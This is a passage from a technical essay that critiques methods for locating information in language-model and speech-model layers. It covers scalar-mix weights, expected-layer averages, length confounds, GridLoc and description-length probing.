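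The change can be larger over a longer distance. If ten layers each add a vector of that length, moving the same weight across all ten changes the mix by up to 10%. The data therefore say more about which region of the network has the weight than about which layer within it. (Even a 1% change can matter if the new part happens to be what the probe needs. In that case, training has a reason to prefer one neighbour over the other.)

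Redundancy also gives another explanation for smooth weight curves. When training adjusts the raw number $r_\ell$ of a layer, it follows the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_\ell} = \gamma\, s_\ell\; g \cdot (h_\ell - \bar h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error on an example, $g$ is the gradient of that error with respect to the mix, and $\bar h$ is the current weighted average of the layers. If two neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and start with the same weight, they get nearly the same adjustment, so their weights stay close. The curves for BERTje and multilingual BERT could be smooth for this reason alone. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* instead takes the smoothness as a sign that the models gradually add and then remove useful information. That may also be true, since similar hidden states generally hold similar information, but a smooth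 curve could still peak in the wrong place.

A recent experiment shows that the weights can matter little to the result. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained linear probes on scalar mixes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had answered a question correctly. Each probe was trained in one of six languages and tested in others. The probes read either the last token of the question or the last token of the answer. At the end of the answer, the early layers had low weights and the middle layers had higher ones, while the weights at the end of the question were more even.

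Kyriakou and colleagues then fixed all the mixing weights to be equal and trained only the rest of the probe. It performed about as well as the version with trained mixing weights, and neither was consistently better. They explain that neighbouring layers are similar, so even a plain average preserves most of the information, and that the probe can use its own 4,096 weights to recover it. Probes with quite different mixing weights can therefore perform equally well.

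Kyriakou and colleagues do not conclude that the information is spread evenly across layers. To locate it, they removed three neighbouring layers at a time from the trained probes. They did this both by setting those layers' weights to zero and rescaling the rest, and by replacing the layers' contribution to the probe's output with their contribution for a different question. Removing middle layers did the most harm. The results for learned and equal weights were very similar, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92 in all eight combinations of model, dataset and token. Since the pattern also appears with equal weights, they attribute it to the hidden states themselves.

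This argument is reasonable, and it is stronger evidence than the weight plot that the middle layers hold the information. But removing a layer from a trained probe only measures how much that probe relied on the layer. Another layer might hold the same information along a direction the probe doesn't use. Their formula also doesn't normalise the hidden states, so layers with large values would contribute more to both versions of the probe. This could explain some of the agreement between them.

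Kyriakou and colleagues also found that removing layers with larger learned weights tended to do more harm. This supports Kuznetsov and Gurevych's weaker claim that the weights show what the probe uses. It is less informative about what each layer holds, because removing a layer with a large weight generally changes the mix more.

### Training choices that shape the weights

A scalar mix applies the same probe direction $v$ to every layer, so a layer can encode the property perfectly and still get no weight. In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers, one that is +1 or −1 depending on the property and one that is large random noise.

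| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | property | noise |
| Layer 20 | noise | property |

A probe on either layer alone would be right every time, but a probe on the mix has to rely on one of them. If $v$ reads the first number, layer 20 contributes only noise, so its weight should fall towards zero. If $v$ reads the second number, the same happens to layer 5. Both solutions classify every example correctly, and which one training finds depends on the starting values. In a plot of the weights, the information would appear to be at layer 5 in the first case and at layer 20 in the second.

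A probe can also give large weights to an uninformative layer, as in the earlier example of a concatenated probe that used layer 13 only to correct layer 14. The same problem affects the weights that a probe gives to the individual numbers in a hidden state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the weights of 150 linear probes with their activation patterns, the directions in which the probes' inputs varied along with their outputs. The activation pattern was almost the same as the difference between the average "yes" and "no" examples, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). The median similarity between the probe's weights and the activation pattern was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The weights also varied more than the activation pattern did with the choice of training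 questions.

The length of training limits how uneven the mixing weights can become. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used the Adam optimiser, as did Toshniwal and colleagues. Adam typically changes a raw number by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand steps can move it by about 1, which makes a layer's weight at most about 2.72 times that of a layer whose raw number hasn't changed. Making up for a tenfold difference in scale takes a gap of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, between two raw numbers. If training stops early, nearly equal weights may only mean that they had too little time to separate.

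A penalty on the mixing weights can also make them more even, as in ELMo, where a strong penalty produced almost a plain average of the layers. The weights also depend on the function that computes them from the raw numbers. A plot of sparsemax weights will usually look more localised than one of softmax weights, with many layers at exactly zero, even if the hidden states are the same.

Kyriakou and colleagues measured how much the weights depended on the random seed. The spread between probes trained in different languages was only 0.49 to 0.84 times the spread between probes that differed only in their seed. They take this as evidence that the layer pattern is largely independent of the language, and the layer rankings did agree fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 between languages. But the small spread also means that most of the difference between the plots for one French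 probe and one Japanese probe would probably be noise.

### Direct tests in speech models

Speech research offers the most direct test, because weighted sums are part of its standard benchmark. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tasks in which the speech model stays frozen and researchers train only a small network for each task. The input to that network is a learned weighted sum of the model's layers. For the base version of wav2vec 2.0, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* reports that using the weighted sum instead of the last layer cut the error rate in recognising phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) from 28.4% to 5.7%.

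The same paper tests whether the weights show which layers are best. To remove the effect of scale, the researchers normalised every layer before training the weighted sum. They then trained a separate network on each odd-numbered layer and compared its score with that layer's weight. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and weights, which is 1 if both rank the layers in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

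| Task | Rank correlation between weight and single-layer score |
|---|---|
| Recognising phonemes | 0.39 |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.49 |
| Recognising emotion | 0.37 |
| Converting one voice to another | −0.69 |
| Removing noise from speech | 0.71 |

The weights did not show which layer was best for identifying speakers in either HuBERT Large or wav2vec 2.0 Large. They also changed abruptly from one layer to the next where the single-layer scores changed smoothly, as we might expect if weight can shift between similar layers. The paper concludes that layer weights are not informative and recommends testing each layer separately.

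Four of the five correlations are positive, so a layer with a large weight is more likely than not to be one of the better ones, and "not informative" is a little too strong. The p-values for those four are all below 0.05, but they are probably too low because neighbouring layers are not independent. Correlations of 0.4 or 0.5 are also too weak to justify choosing a layer from a weight plot, let alone drawing conclusions about the model.

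Some of the mismatch may arise because a layer that scores low on its own can still be worth weighting heavily if it supplies something that the better layers lack. *A Systematic Comparison of Phonetic Aware Techniques for Speech Enhancement* (2022) suggests this for a system that uses HuBERT to remove noise from speech. When the system used one layer at a time, its results mostly followed how well each layer distinguished phonemes, but the learned weights gave more importance to lower layers. The weighted average also worked better than any single layer, so the lower layers probably contributed something.

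*Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports a similar contrast. The upper layers held the most information about phonemes, but a system trained to reconstruct clean sound gave layer 0 a large weight. This is a problem only if the weights are used to find phonemes, since the system was learning to reproduce sound and layer 0 is rich in acoustic detail. The large weight also fits the high correlation of 0.71 for noise removal in the table, where the lower layers did best. At most, then, the weights show which layers are useful for the task the probe was trained on.

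In voice conversion, the training task can differ from the one the researchers care about. The system should keep the words of a recording but change the voice to that of a chosen target speaker. It is trained on 60 recordings of the target speaker and none of the people whose voices it will convert. A layer that reveals the speaker's identity does no harm during training, because the speaker is always the target, but in the test it leaves traces of the original voice in the output. The weights can therefore favour layers that are bad for conversion, which probably explains the negative correlation.

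A single layer can outperform the weighted sum. With HuBERT Large, the best layer had a distortion of 7.06, compared with 7.22 for the weighted sum (lower is better). With Data2vec Large, the figures were 6.75 and 7.02. Training could have put nearly all the weight on the best layer, so it must have failed to find the weights that work best on new voices. Some models also had a single layer that beat the weighted sum at identifying speakers, recognising emotion or removing noise. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, likewise found that one layer often matched or beat all layers combined on speech recognition and language understanding.

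The same issue arises in detecting fake audio. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which layers 4 to 7 of large models had the highest learned weights. It objects that those weights were learned from one kind of data, and so don't show which layers work on other kinds. In this case, the highest weights seem to have been on roughly the right layers. For the speech model XLS-R, the best single layer on a collection of recordings from outside the laboratory was layer 6, with an error rate of 5.6%. But a method that pooled all the layers had an error rate of 9.8% on the same recordings, so it did not make good use of layer 6.

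Kyriakou and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their language models. Removing some of the later layers from a trained probe could improve its predictions in new languages. They suggest that the probe had learned something specific to its training language from those layers.

### What would make a weight plot informative

A plot of mixing weights is useful only if the layers were on the same scale before training, and it should show how much the weights vary across several random seeds and starting values. The learning rate also matters. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, speaker identification accuracy with the weighted sum on HuBERT Base rose from 67.4% at the default learning rate to 81.4% at a much higher one. Weights from the default run would therefore come from a system well below its best accuracy.

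Researchers should also report the score with equal weights. If it is about the same as with learned weights, the data provide little reason to prefer either set, and the plot shouldn't be used to rank layers. Where learned weights do help, summing them over groups of neighbouring layers gives a more stable result than comparing single layers. A claim such as "layers 12 to 16 have 60% of the weight" can remain true when some weight shifts between neighbouring layers, while "layer 14 has the largest weight" may not.

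Two controls would show what the plot looks like when the answer is known. One is to train the same mix on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did with ordinary probes. If the weights peak in the same place as for the real task, the peak probably comes from the hidden states' geometry or from the training procedure. The other is to add a weak artificial signal to one layer's hidden states, after the model has run, and use that signal as the label. If the weights don't peak at that layer, there is little reason to trust them on a real property.

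Another check follows from the activation pattern and needs no extra training. For each layer, researchers can calculate the correlation between the probe's reading, $v \cdot h_\ell$, and the correct label on held-out examples. Multiplying a layer's hidden states by ten doesn't change this correlation, and two identical layers always get the same value, however the probe divides the weight between them. The check can still miss information along directions other than $v$.

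Only probes trained separately on each layer can find that information, because each probe learns its own direction. For SUPERB, this takes a lot of compute, and the researchers tested only odd-numbered layers on five of the fifteen tasks. A weighted sum needs a single run. For a linear probe on stored hidden states, training 33 probes instead of one usually adds little compute, so there is little reason to rely on the weights to locate the information.

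## Why the average layer of a task can mislead

The centre of gravity weights each layer number by the probe's mixing weight, so anything that distorts the weights also distorts the average. The expected layer avoids this by weighting layers by gains in score instead. But both averages reduce a curve to one number, and both can change for reasons unrelated to where the model encodes the information.

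### Different curves with the same average

BERT-large has 25 hidden states per token, numbered 0 to 24. Here are four ways a probe could weight them:

| Mixing weights | Centre of gravity | Standard deviation | Divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all layers | 12 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Half on layer 0, half on layer 24 | 12 | 12 | 2.53 |
| Half on layer 11, half on layer 13 | 12 | 1 | 2.53 |
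| All on layer 12 | 12 | 0 | 3.22 |

"Around layer 12" is a fair description of the last two cases but not of the second, where layer 12 has no weight. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Tenney and colleagues reported alongside their averages. It distinguishes the equal weights from the other cases, but not the second case from the third, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the layers are. The standard deviation of the layer number does, so it can be used to distinguish those two cases.

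Proto-roles and relations in BERT-large come close to the first case. Their nearly flat layer weights explain much of the weak correlation (0.319) that Niu and colleagues found between the tasks' centres of gravity and the pipeline order. Without these two tasks, the correlation rises to 0.87. The low figure therefore isn't strong evidence against a pipeline, but the higher one isn't strong evidence for it either, since it is based on only six tasks and the other two were excluded after the fact.

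The expected layer can also be one that doesn't improve the score. If half of a task's gain came from adding layer 1 and the other half from adding layer 23, the expected layer would be 12, even though adding layer 12 contributed nothing.

Some properties can't be usefully assigned to a single layer. Li and Subramani could read inflection with a linear probe throughout their 25 models. An average layer weighted by the probe's scores would fall near the middle of each model, regardless of how the model processed inflection. The expected layer would be based only on the small gains above layer 0.

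Reporting the best layer instead of an average also has problems. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) calls it opportunistic, especially when different effects peak at different layers. For one construction, the paper compared two grammatical contrasts in 13 models, and the contrasts peaked at different layers in every model. The paper therefore reports the fraction of layers at which an effect holds in the predicted direction, after a correction for testing many layers. This fraction shows how widespread an effect is, but not whether it occurs early or late, so it can't replace an average when the question is about order.

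### When a score falls

Adding a layer can lower a probe's score, and the expected layer handles this badly. In the earlier example, five probes scored 70, 80, 86, 88 and 88, and the expected layer was 1.56. If the last score is 86 instead, the last gain is −2, and the expected layer becomes

$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 2 \times 6 + 3 \times 2 + 4 \times (-2)}{10 + 6 + 2 - 2} = \frac{20}{16} = 1.25$$

The task now seems to need fewer layers, although the only change is that the last probe did worse.

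With larger drops, the result may not be a layer at all. Suppose a model has two layers above the embedding:

| Scores | Gains | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 73, 71 | 3, −2 | −1 |
| 70, 68, 71 | −2, 3 | 4 |
| 70, 73, 70 | 3, −3 | undefined |

Results for a large model are unlikely to be this extreme, but the top score still has a great deal of influence. Rearranging the definition shows why:

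$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (S_L - S_\ell)}{S_L - S_0}$$

The top score $S_L$ appears in every term, so an error in it affects the average much more than the same error in a middle score.

Proto-roles in BERT-large had an expected layer of 9.93 and, in the edge-probing experiments, a total gain of 6.2 points. If the cumulative probes gained about as much, lowering the top-layer score by one point would reduce the expected layer to about 7.2, and raising it by one point would increase the expected layer to 11.9. Lowering it by 0.2 points would give proto-roles about the same expected layer as coreference, 9.47. Each score on this task was only accurate to about ±1. The probes share some of that error, but the order of proto-roles, coreference and relations is still very uncertain because their expected layers are within about half a layer of each other.

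One fix is to replace each score with the best score so far. This is reasonable because a probe could always ignore a new layer, and it restores the 1.56 in the example above. But it also turns one lucky high score into a permanent gain, so it is best to average each score over several training runs first.

Niu and colleagues call the drops in the BERT results prevalent and substantial, and take them as evidence that scores are a poor measure of what the layers contain. But drops near the top don't make the large early gains meaningless.

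### The length of the examples

Even with perfectly measured scores, the expected layer depends on which examples are in the test set. Slobodkin and colleagues showed this with context length, the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make a prediction. They approximated it by the distance from the first to the last token in the labelled spans. This is the length of the name when the task is to label a name, and the distance between the two words when it is to label a grammatical relation.

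The experiments used BERT-base and all the original tasks except part of speech. Each probe was trained on examples of all lengths, and the test examples were then divided into four length ranges: 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, and 9 or more. Training separate probes for each range would have taken more compute.

In all four ranges, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared only dependencies of length 9 or more with entities of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer. They also found that semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every range, but a lower one when all the semantic roles were very short and all the constituents were long.

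Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An invented example with two tasks shows how it works:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Expected layer, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 80% | 6.2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 20% | 4.8 |

Task A needs one fewer layer than task B for both short and long examples. Its overall average is still higher because most of its examples are long.

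This calculation assumes that the score rises by the same amount for short and long examples. In general, the expected layer weights each group by its gain as well as by its size. If the score is accuracy, then

$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_g p_g\, G_g\, E_g}{\sum_g p_g\, G_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of examples in group $g$, $G_g$ is the group's gain from layer 0 to the top, and $E_g$ is its expected layer.

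A reversal can therefore occur even when both tasks have the same mix of lengths. Suppose half the examples in each task are long. On task A, the probe gains 5 points on short examples and 20 on long ones, while on task B it gains 20 on short examples and 5 on long ones. The overall expected layers are again 6.2 for task A and 4.8 for task B, even though task A has the lower expected layer on both short and long examples.

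### Two ways to control for length

Slobodkin and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one, the controlled effect, is to report the expected layer separately for each range of lengths. The other is the natural direct effect, which compares two tasks as if they had the same mix of lengths:

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_c \big(E_{2,c} - E_{1,c}\big)\, P_1(c)$$

Here $E_{1,c}$ and $E_{2,c}$ are the expected layers of the two tasks for examples in length range $c$, and $P_1(c)$ is the share of the first task's examples in that range. For the invented tasks A and B, the natural direct effect is 1 whichever task supplies the mix of lengths, correctly showing that B needs one more layer. It is also 1 in the version with unequal gains, because it calculates an expected layer for each range before averaging. Resampling the test sets to match their lengths and then calculating one expected layer per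 task would not do this.

On BERT, this control sometimes greatly changed the gap between two tasks' expected layers. For one pair, the gap became more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, though the ratio was so high mainly because the original gap was only about 0.025 of a layer. For another pair, the gap shrank by 86%, from about 0.85 of a layer to 0.12. In some pairs, the order of the two tasks' expected layers reversed.

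Slobodkin and colleagues also calculated how far each task's expected layer could move under any mix of example lengths. By combining these ranges, they found 196 possible rankings of the seven tasks. One ranking is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles.

So a ranking from one dataset may not hold for another. But the measurements still rule out 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. The count also includes cases where each task has its own mix of lengths, even one in which every example falls into the same range, so ordinary datasets would produce far fewer rankings.

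Controlling for length can also strengthen the case for a pipeline. The main exception to the pipeline order in BERT-large was that entities came before dependencies. In BERT-base, dependencies come first at every length, which fits the pipeline better, so the original exception may have been partly due to the lengths of the examples.

Span length is also only a rough guide to how much context a prediction needs. In the sentence about someone who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity "toronto" is a single word, but BERT had to use other words to identify it as a team. Two tasks with the same span lengths can therefore need very different amounts of context.

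Whether to control for the distance between linked words depends on the claim. If coreference usually links distant words, then it does need more layers in ordinary text, and controlling for distance would remove part of what makes the task hard. But if the claim is that BERT handles coreference late because coreference concerns meaning, distance is a rival explanation and should be controlled for.

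### Other differences between datasets

Slobodkin and colleagues present context length as only one example of a factor that could affect the order. Another possible factor is the number of test cases a probe can get right by memorising training labels. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) counted the test cases whose spans also appear in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data and again in the test data, a probe can label it correctly without using context.

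The table compares their figures with the expected layers for BERT-large.

| Task | Expected layer | Test cases a probe could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 98% |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 45% |
| Entities | 4.64 | 71% |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 38% |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 32% |
| Relations | 9.40 | 3% |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 37% |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 5% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of −0.86, so tasks with more repeated cases tend to have lower expected layers. Repetition may contribute to the order, because a probe at layer 0 can already learn many of the repeated cases, and the expected layer counts only what the probe gains after that. But the correlation doesn't show that repetition causes the order. With only eight tasks, which differ in length, repetition, number of labels and amount of training data, many properties could correlate with the pipeline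 order by chance.

Repetition affects the scores themselves. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the repeated cases from one part-of-speech test, accuracy fell by 15% for a linear probe on BERT-base and by 72% for one on a version of BERT with random weights. They used only the top layer, so their experiments don't show how the expected layers would change. Running cumulative scoring on the filtered test sets would be a useful check.

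### Are layer numbers only ordinal?

More fundamentally, Niu and colleagues call it a statistical fallacy to weight gains by layer number, because layer numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. Places in a race are also ordinal, since the top two runners may finish a second apart and the third a minute later.

Averaging layer numbers is legitimate because a layer number counts how many layers the model has run. For example, "the cases that improved needed 3.4 layers on average" makes sense even if some layers do more than others. But the average doesn't measure how much processing those cases needed, because layer 2 may change the hidden states far more than layer 20.

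The order of two tasks can depend on how depth is measured. Suppose task C makes all its gain at layer 5, while task D makes half at layer 1 and half at layer 8. Their expected layers are 5 and 4.5, so D seems to come first. If we instead measured depth by how much the hidden states had changed, layer 8 might be at depth 10, while layers 1 and 5 stayed at depths 1 and 5. The average for D would then be 5.5, and C would come first.

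Researchers can check whether a comparison has this problem by plotting the share of its total gain that each task has reached by each layer. By layer 1, D has reached 50% and C 0%, but by layer 5, C has reached 100% and D is still at 50%. Because the curves cross, the order of the two averages depends on how the layers are spaced. If one task is ahead or level at every layer, its average layer can't be later than the other's under any spacing, so the ordinal objection applies only to pairs of tasks whose curves cross.

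Niu and colleagues also tried a measure based only on rank order. For each task, they ranked the layers by gain and calculated how closely that ranking followed depth. This measure still correlated strongly with the pipeline order, at −0.793 (negative because a lower value of the measure means the larger gains come later). The original result was therefore not mainly due to treating the layer numbers as evenly spaced.

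### Late or merely spread out

Their stronger objection is that BERT may hold surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side throughout its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly, so tasks about meaning may not be late. They point out that the gains peaked in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them.

A simple calculation shows that this could produce expected layers like those in BERT-large. Suppose a share $a$ of the gain comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over all 24 layers. The even part has an average of 12.5, so

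$$E_\Delta = a \times 1 + (1 - a) \times 12.5$$

With $a = 0.8$, the expected layer is 3.3, close to the value for part of speech. With $a = 0.25$, it is 9.6, close to the values for coreference, proto-roles and relations. The largest gain is at layer 1 in both cases.

To support this explanation, Niu and colleagues show that the divergence of the gains from an even spread also follows the pipeline order, with a correlation of −0.869, which they note is stronger than the −0.793 for their ranking measure. But eight tasks are too few to tell which measure fits better, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.87 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.98. The expected layer correlates even more strongly with the pipeline order, at 0.933, but this doesn't settle which measure fits better either.

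Both explanations are consistent with proto-roles benefiting more from the later layers than part of speech does. The data support this conclusion, which follows if the gains for proto-roles are spread over all 24 layers while those for part of speech are mostly over by layer 4. But the data don't show that BERT finishes processing syntax before it starts on meaning, and the large gains at layer 1 for most tasks are evidence against such a strict sequence. Tenney and colleagues could reply that those early gains come from shortcuts, but then the expected layer partly measures how many shortcuts each dataset allows.

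### GridLoc and the variation between sentences

A scalar mix uses the same weights for every sentence, so it can't show whether the best layer varies from one sentence to the next. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc to find out. At each layer, a small recurrent network processes the whole sentence and assigns each token a weight. GridLoc uses these weights to sum the token vectors into one vector per layer. It then assigns each layer a weight based on that layer's vector, takes the weighted sum of these vectors, and passes the result to a small classifier. Both sets of weights can change with the sentence.

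They trained GridLoc on BERT-base for ten tasks that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had earlier used to argue for the same layered picture. Two tasks concern surface features such as sentence length, three concern syntax, and five concern meaning. They ran each task with 20 random seeds and recorded the results after each of 30 passes through the training data.

The layer with the largest weight had a moderate rank correlation of 0.503 with the order surface, syntax, meaning. Without the surface tasks, the correlation fell to 0.134. GridLoc could therefore separate surface features from the rest, but not syntax from meaning. But the "meaning" tasks included tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. A reviewer said these are arguably grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Such labels could hide a real difference between syntax and meaning.

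The preferred layer also varied between sentences. In the 12-layer model, the standard deviation was more than one layer for six of the ten tasks, and it was 2.36 layers for tense. On the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, it was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another. Only the run with the larger standard deviation had a cluster of sentences for which layer 12 had the largest weight.

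BERT's weights stay frozen, so differences between seeds must come from the probe. Like mixing weights, GridLoc's layer weights can shift between similar layers without much effect on the predictions. Training adjusts them to reduce the same error as the rest of the probe, although Niu and colleagues argue that such weights are less prone to overfitting because they aren't the target of training. The variation between seeds is a good reason not to trust the weights from a single run, but it is weaker evidence that BERT itself processes each sentence at different layers.

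The token weights were more stable. For most tasks, GridLoc gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and that token was a sensible one, such as the verb for tense or the subject for its number. The exception was a task about the depth of a sentence's parse tree, where prepositions had their largest weight at layer 3.19 on average and nouns at layer 7.33. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that information from the same level of a pipeline can be found at different layers. This evidence also relies on averaging over layer weights, so the same doubts apply to it.

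### How much of the original result holds up

The measurements have held up well. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original findings before disputing their interpretation, and *What's so special about BERT's layers?* reports roughly the same order for four tasks in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one. The paper also warns against picturing the pipeline as neatly ordered. These replications make chance an unlikely explanation for the order, but they do not rule out dataset differences such as length, because those could recur in every language.

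Evidence that doesn't rely on a probe is more useful here. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, which shares an author with the GridLoc paper, reports such evidence from versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. It identifies "magnets", tokens whose direction predicts the length of the other tokens' vectors. In early layers, magnets were mostly function words such as "the", and other vectors that pointed the same way as a magnet were shorter. In late layers, such vectors were mostly longer.

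The researchers then zeroed the strongest magnets at one layer at a time and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random tokens.

| Layer changed | Tokens set to zero | Part-of-speech accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magnets | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| 1 | Random | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| 12 | Magnets | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| 12 | Random | 92.9% | 90.4% |

This fits the view that syntax depends more on early layers and meaning on late ones. But the early change also considerably reduced accuracy on sentiment classification, which was 94.9% without any changes. Part-of-speech tagging is also a special case, because the model has to label every token, and zeroing a token at layer 1 removes most of what identifies the word. The baselines are not entirely consistent either, since the paper reports tagging accuracy of 91.5% for the unmodified model but 94.9% after changes at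 layers 10 and 11. A test with a harder syntactic task would be more convincing.

### Comparing parts of the same sentence

Comparing expected layers is more reliable when the things compared come from the same data. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the expected layer to study the order in which BERT builds the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small structures are the phrases "the concert" and "a major stir", and the large structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". A model could build the small structures first, the large one first, or both in parallel.

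The method replaces the usual classifier with a structural probe, which predicts how many steps apart two words are in the parse tree. If $m_i$ is the scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ for word $i$, the predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$d(i, j) = \lVert B m_i - B m_j \rVert$$

where $B$ is a learned matrix. The researchers connect the words into a tree with the smallest total distance, and count how many of the links are correct. By counting the links in each part of the sentence separately, they get an expected layer for each part from the same series of probes.

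They trained the probes on 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on another 5,000, with five random seeds. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the large structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types they examined. In GPT-2, the expected layers for the large and small structures were close.

This design removes several of the problems with comparing tasks. The sentences, training data and scoring measure are the same for both kinds of structure, and the average score didn't fall in the later layers. But the design doesn't control for distance. Links in the large structure often join words that are further apart, so Slobodkin and colleagues' objection could still apply. The GPT-2 result partly answers it, because the large structure didn't come clearly later even with the same sentences and distances. Distance alone therefore can't explain the difference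 in BERT, although GPT-2 processes text only from left to right and may handle distance differently.

*Derivational Probing* also tests whether the expected layer of a structure matters for BERT's own predictions. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked whether BERT assigned the correct version a higher probability. When BERT-base got a pair wrong, the expected layer of the large structure tended to be earlier than when it got one right. When BERT-large got a pair wrong, the expected layer tended to be later. The paper suggests that the large structure is best built within a certain range of layers, and that both models make mistakes when they build it outside that range.

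The evidence for this is thin. BERT-base was wrong on only 16 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the effects went in opposite directions. The error bars show how much the results varied between probe seeds, not how much they would vary with a different set of mistakes. Harder sentences would produce more errors to compare. Comparing only links of the same length would also show whether BERT builds phrases before clauses or just connects nearby words first.

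## Scoring each layer by what it encodes or adds

A layer's mixing weight depends on the other layers in the mix. Training a separate probe on each layer avoids this, but accuracy can be too coarse to rank the layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo's two recurrent layers with several random seeds. The first layer was more accurate with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and the second was more accurate with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

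Accuracy also doesn't reflect how large a probe or how much training data was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov's alternative accounts for both. Other researchers instead measure what one layer adds to another.

### Description length

Voita and Titov score a layer by how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has that layer's hidden states. With $K$ possible labels, sending one without a probe takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the right label a probability of $p$, it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.15 bits for $p = 0.9$.

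The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the cost of the probe has to count as well. Otherwise, a huge probe that had memorised every label would look perfect. The online code counts this cost indirectly. The sender transmits a small first block of labels with no probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, from the same random seed, and use it to encode the next block. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. If block $b$ contains $n_b$ labels and $p_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it, the total is

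$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{b \ge 2} \; \sum_{i \in \text{block } b} \log_2 p_b(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two layers:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits for layer A | Bits for layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 101–250 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
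| Total | | 250 | 370 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 1,000 bits to encode. Compression is that number divided by the description length, so it is 1,000 / 250 = 4 for layer A and 2.7 for layer B. The last probe on each layer reaches 0.1 bits per label, but the probe on layer A needed fewer examples to get there.

The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed to encode the labels. Training minimises this total, which removes neurons the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each shrank to 33 and 49 neurons when predicting parts of speech. When predicting random labels of the kind Hewitt and Liang used, with one label per word, the same probe kept 214 and 137.

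Those random labels show why description length matters. On layer 0, an ordinary probe scored 96.3% on the random labels and only 93.7% on the real ones, so by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode the random labels better. But the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the description length was never shorter.

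Description length also separated the two recurrent layers more clearly, at 96,000 and 115,000 bits for parts of speech, and their order was the same for every seed. But the two codes rank the recurrent layers differently on two of the paper's seven edge-probing tasks, although the paper reports that they agree. For entities, the variational code is shorter for the first layer (27,000 bits against 30,000), while the online code is shorter for the second (26,000 against 27,000). A small difference in description length is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better.

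Compression is also a poor way to compare tasks. If 90% of yes-or-no labels are "no", knowing that proportion gives a compression of 2.1, even if the hidden states are useless. A task with 48 labels starts from 5.6 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no task, which leaves more room to compress.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) combines description length with a learned layer weighting for nine tasks at 58 points in the training of BERT, using five versions of the model. The description lengths show how well BERT as a whole encodes a task at each point. Any claim about where in the network the task is encoded would still depend on the mixing weights.

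### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA compared

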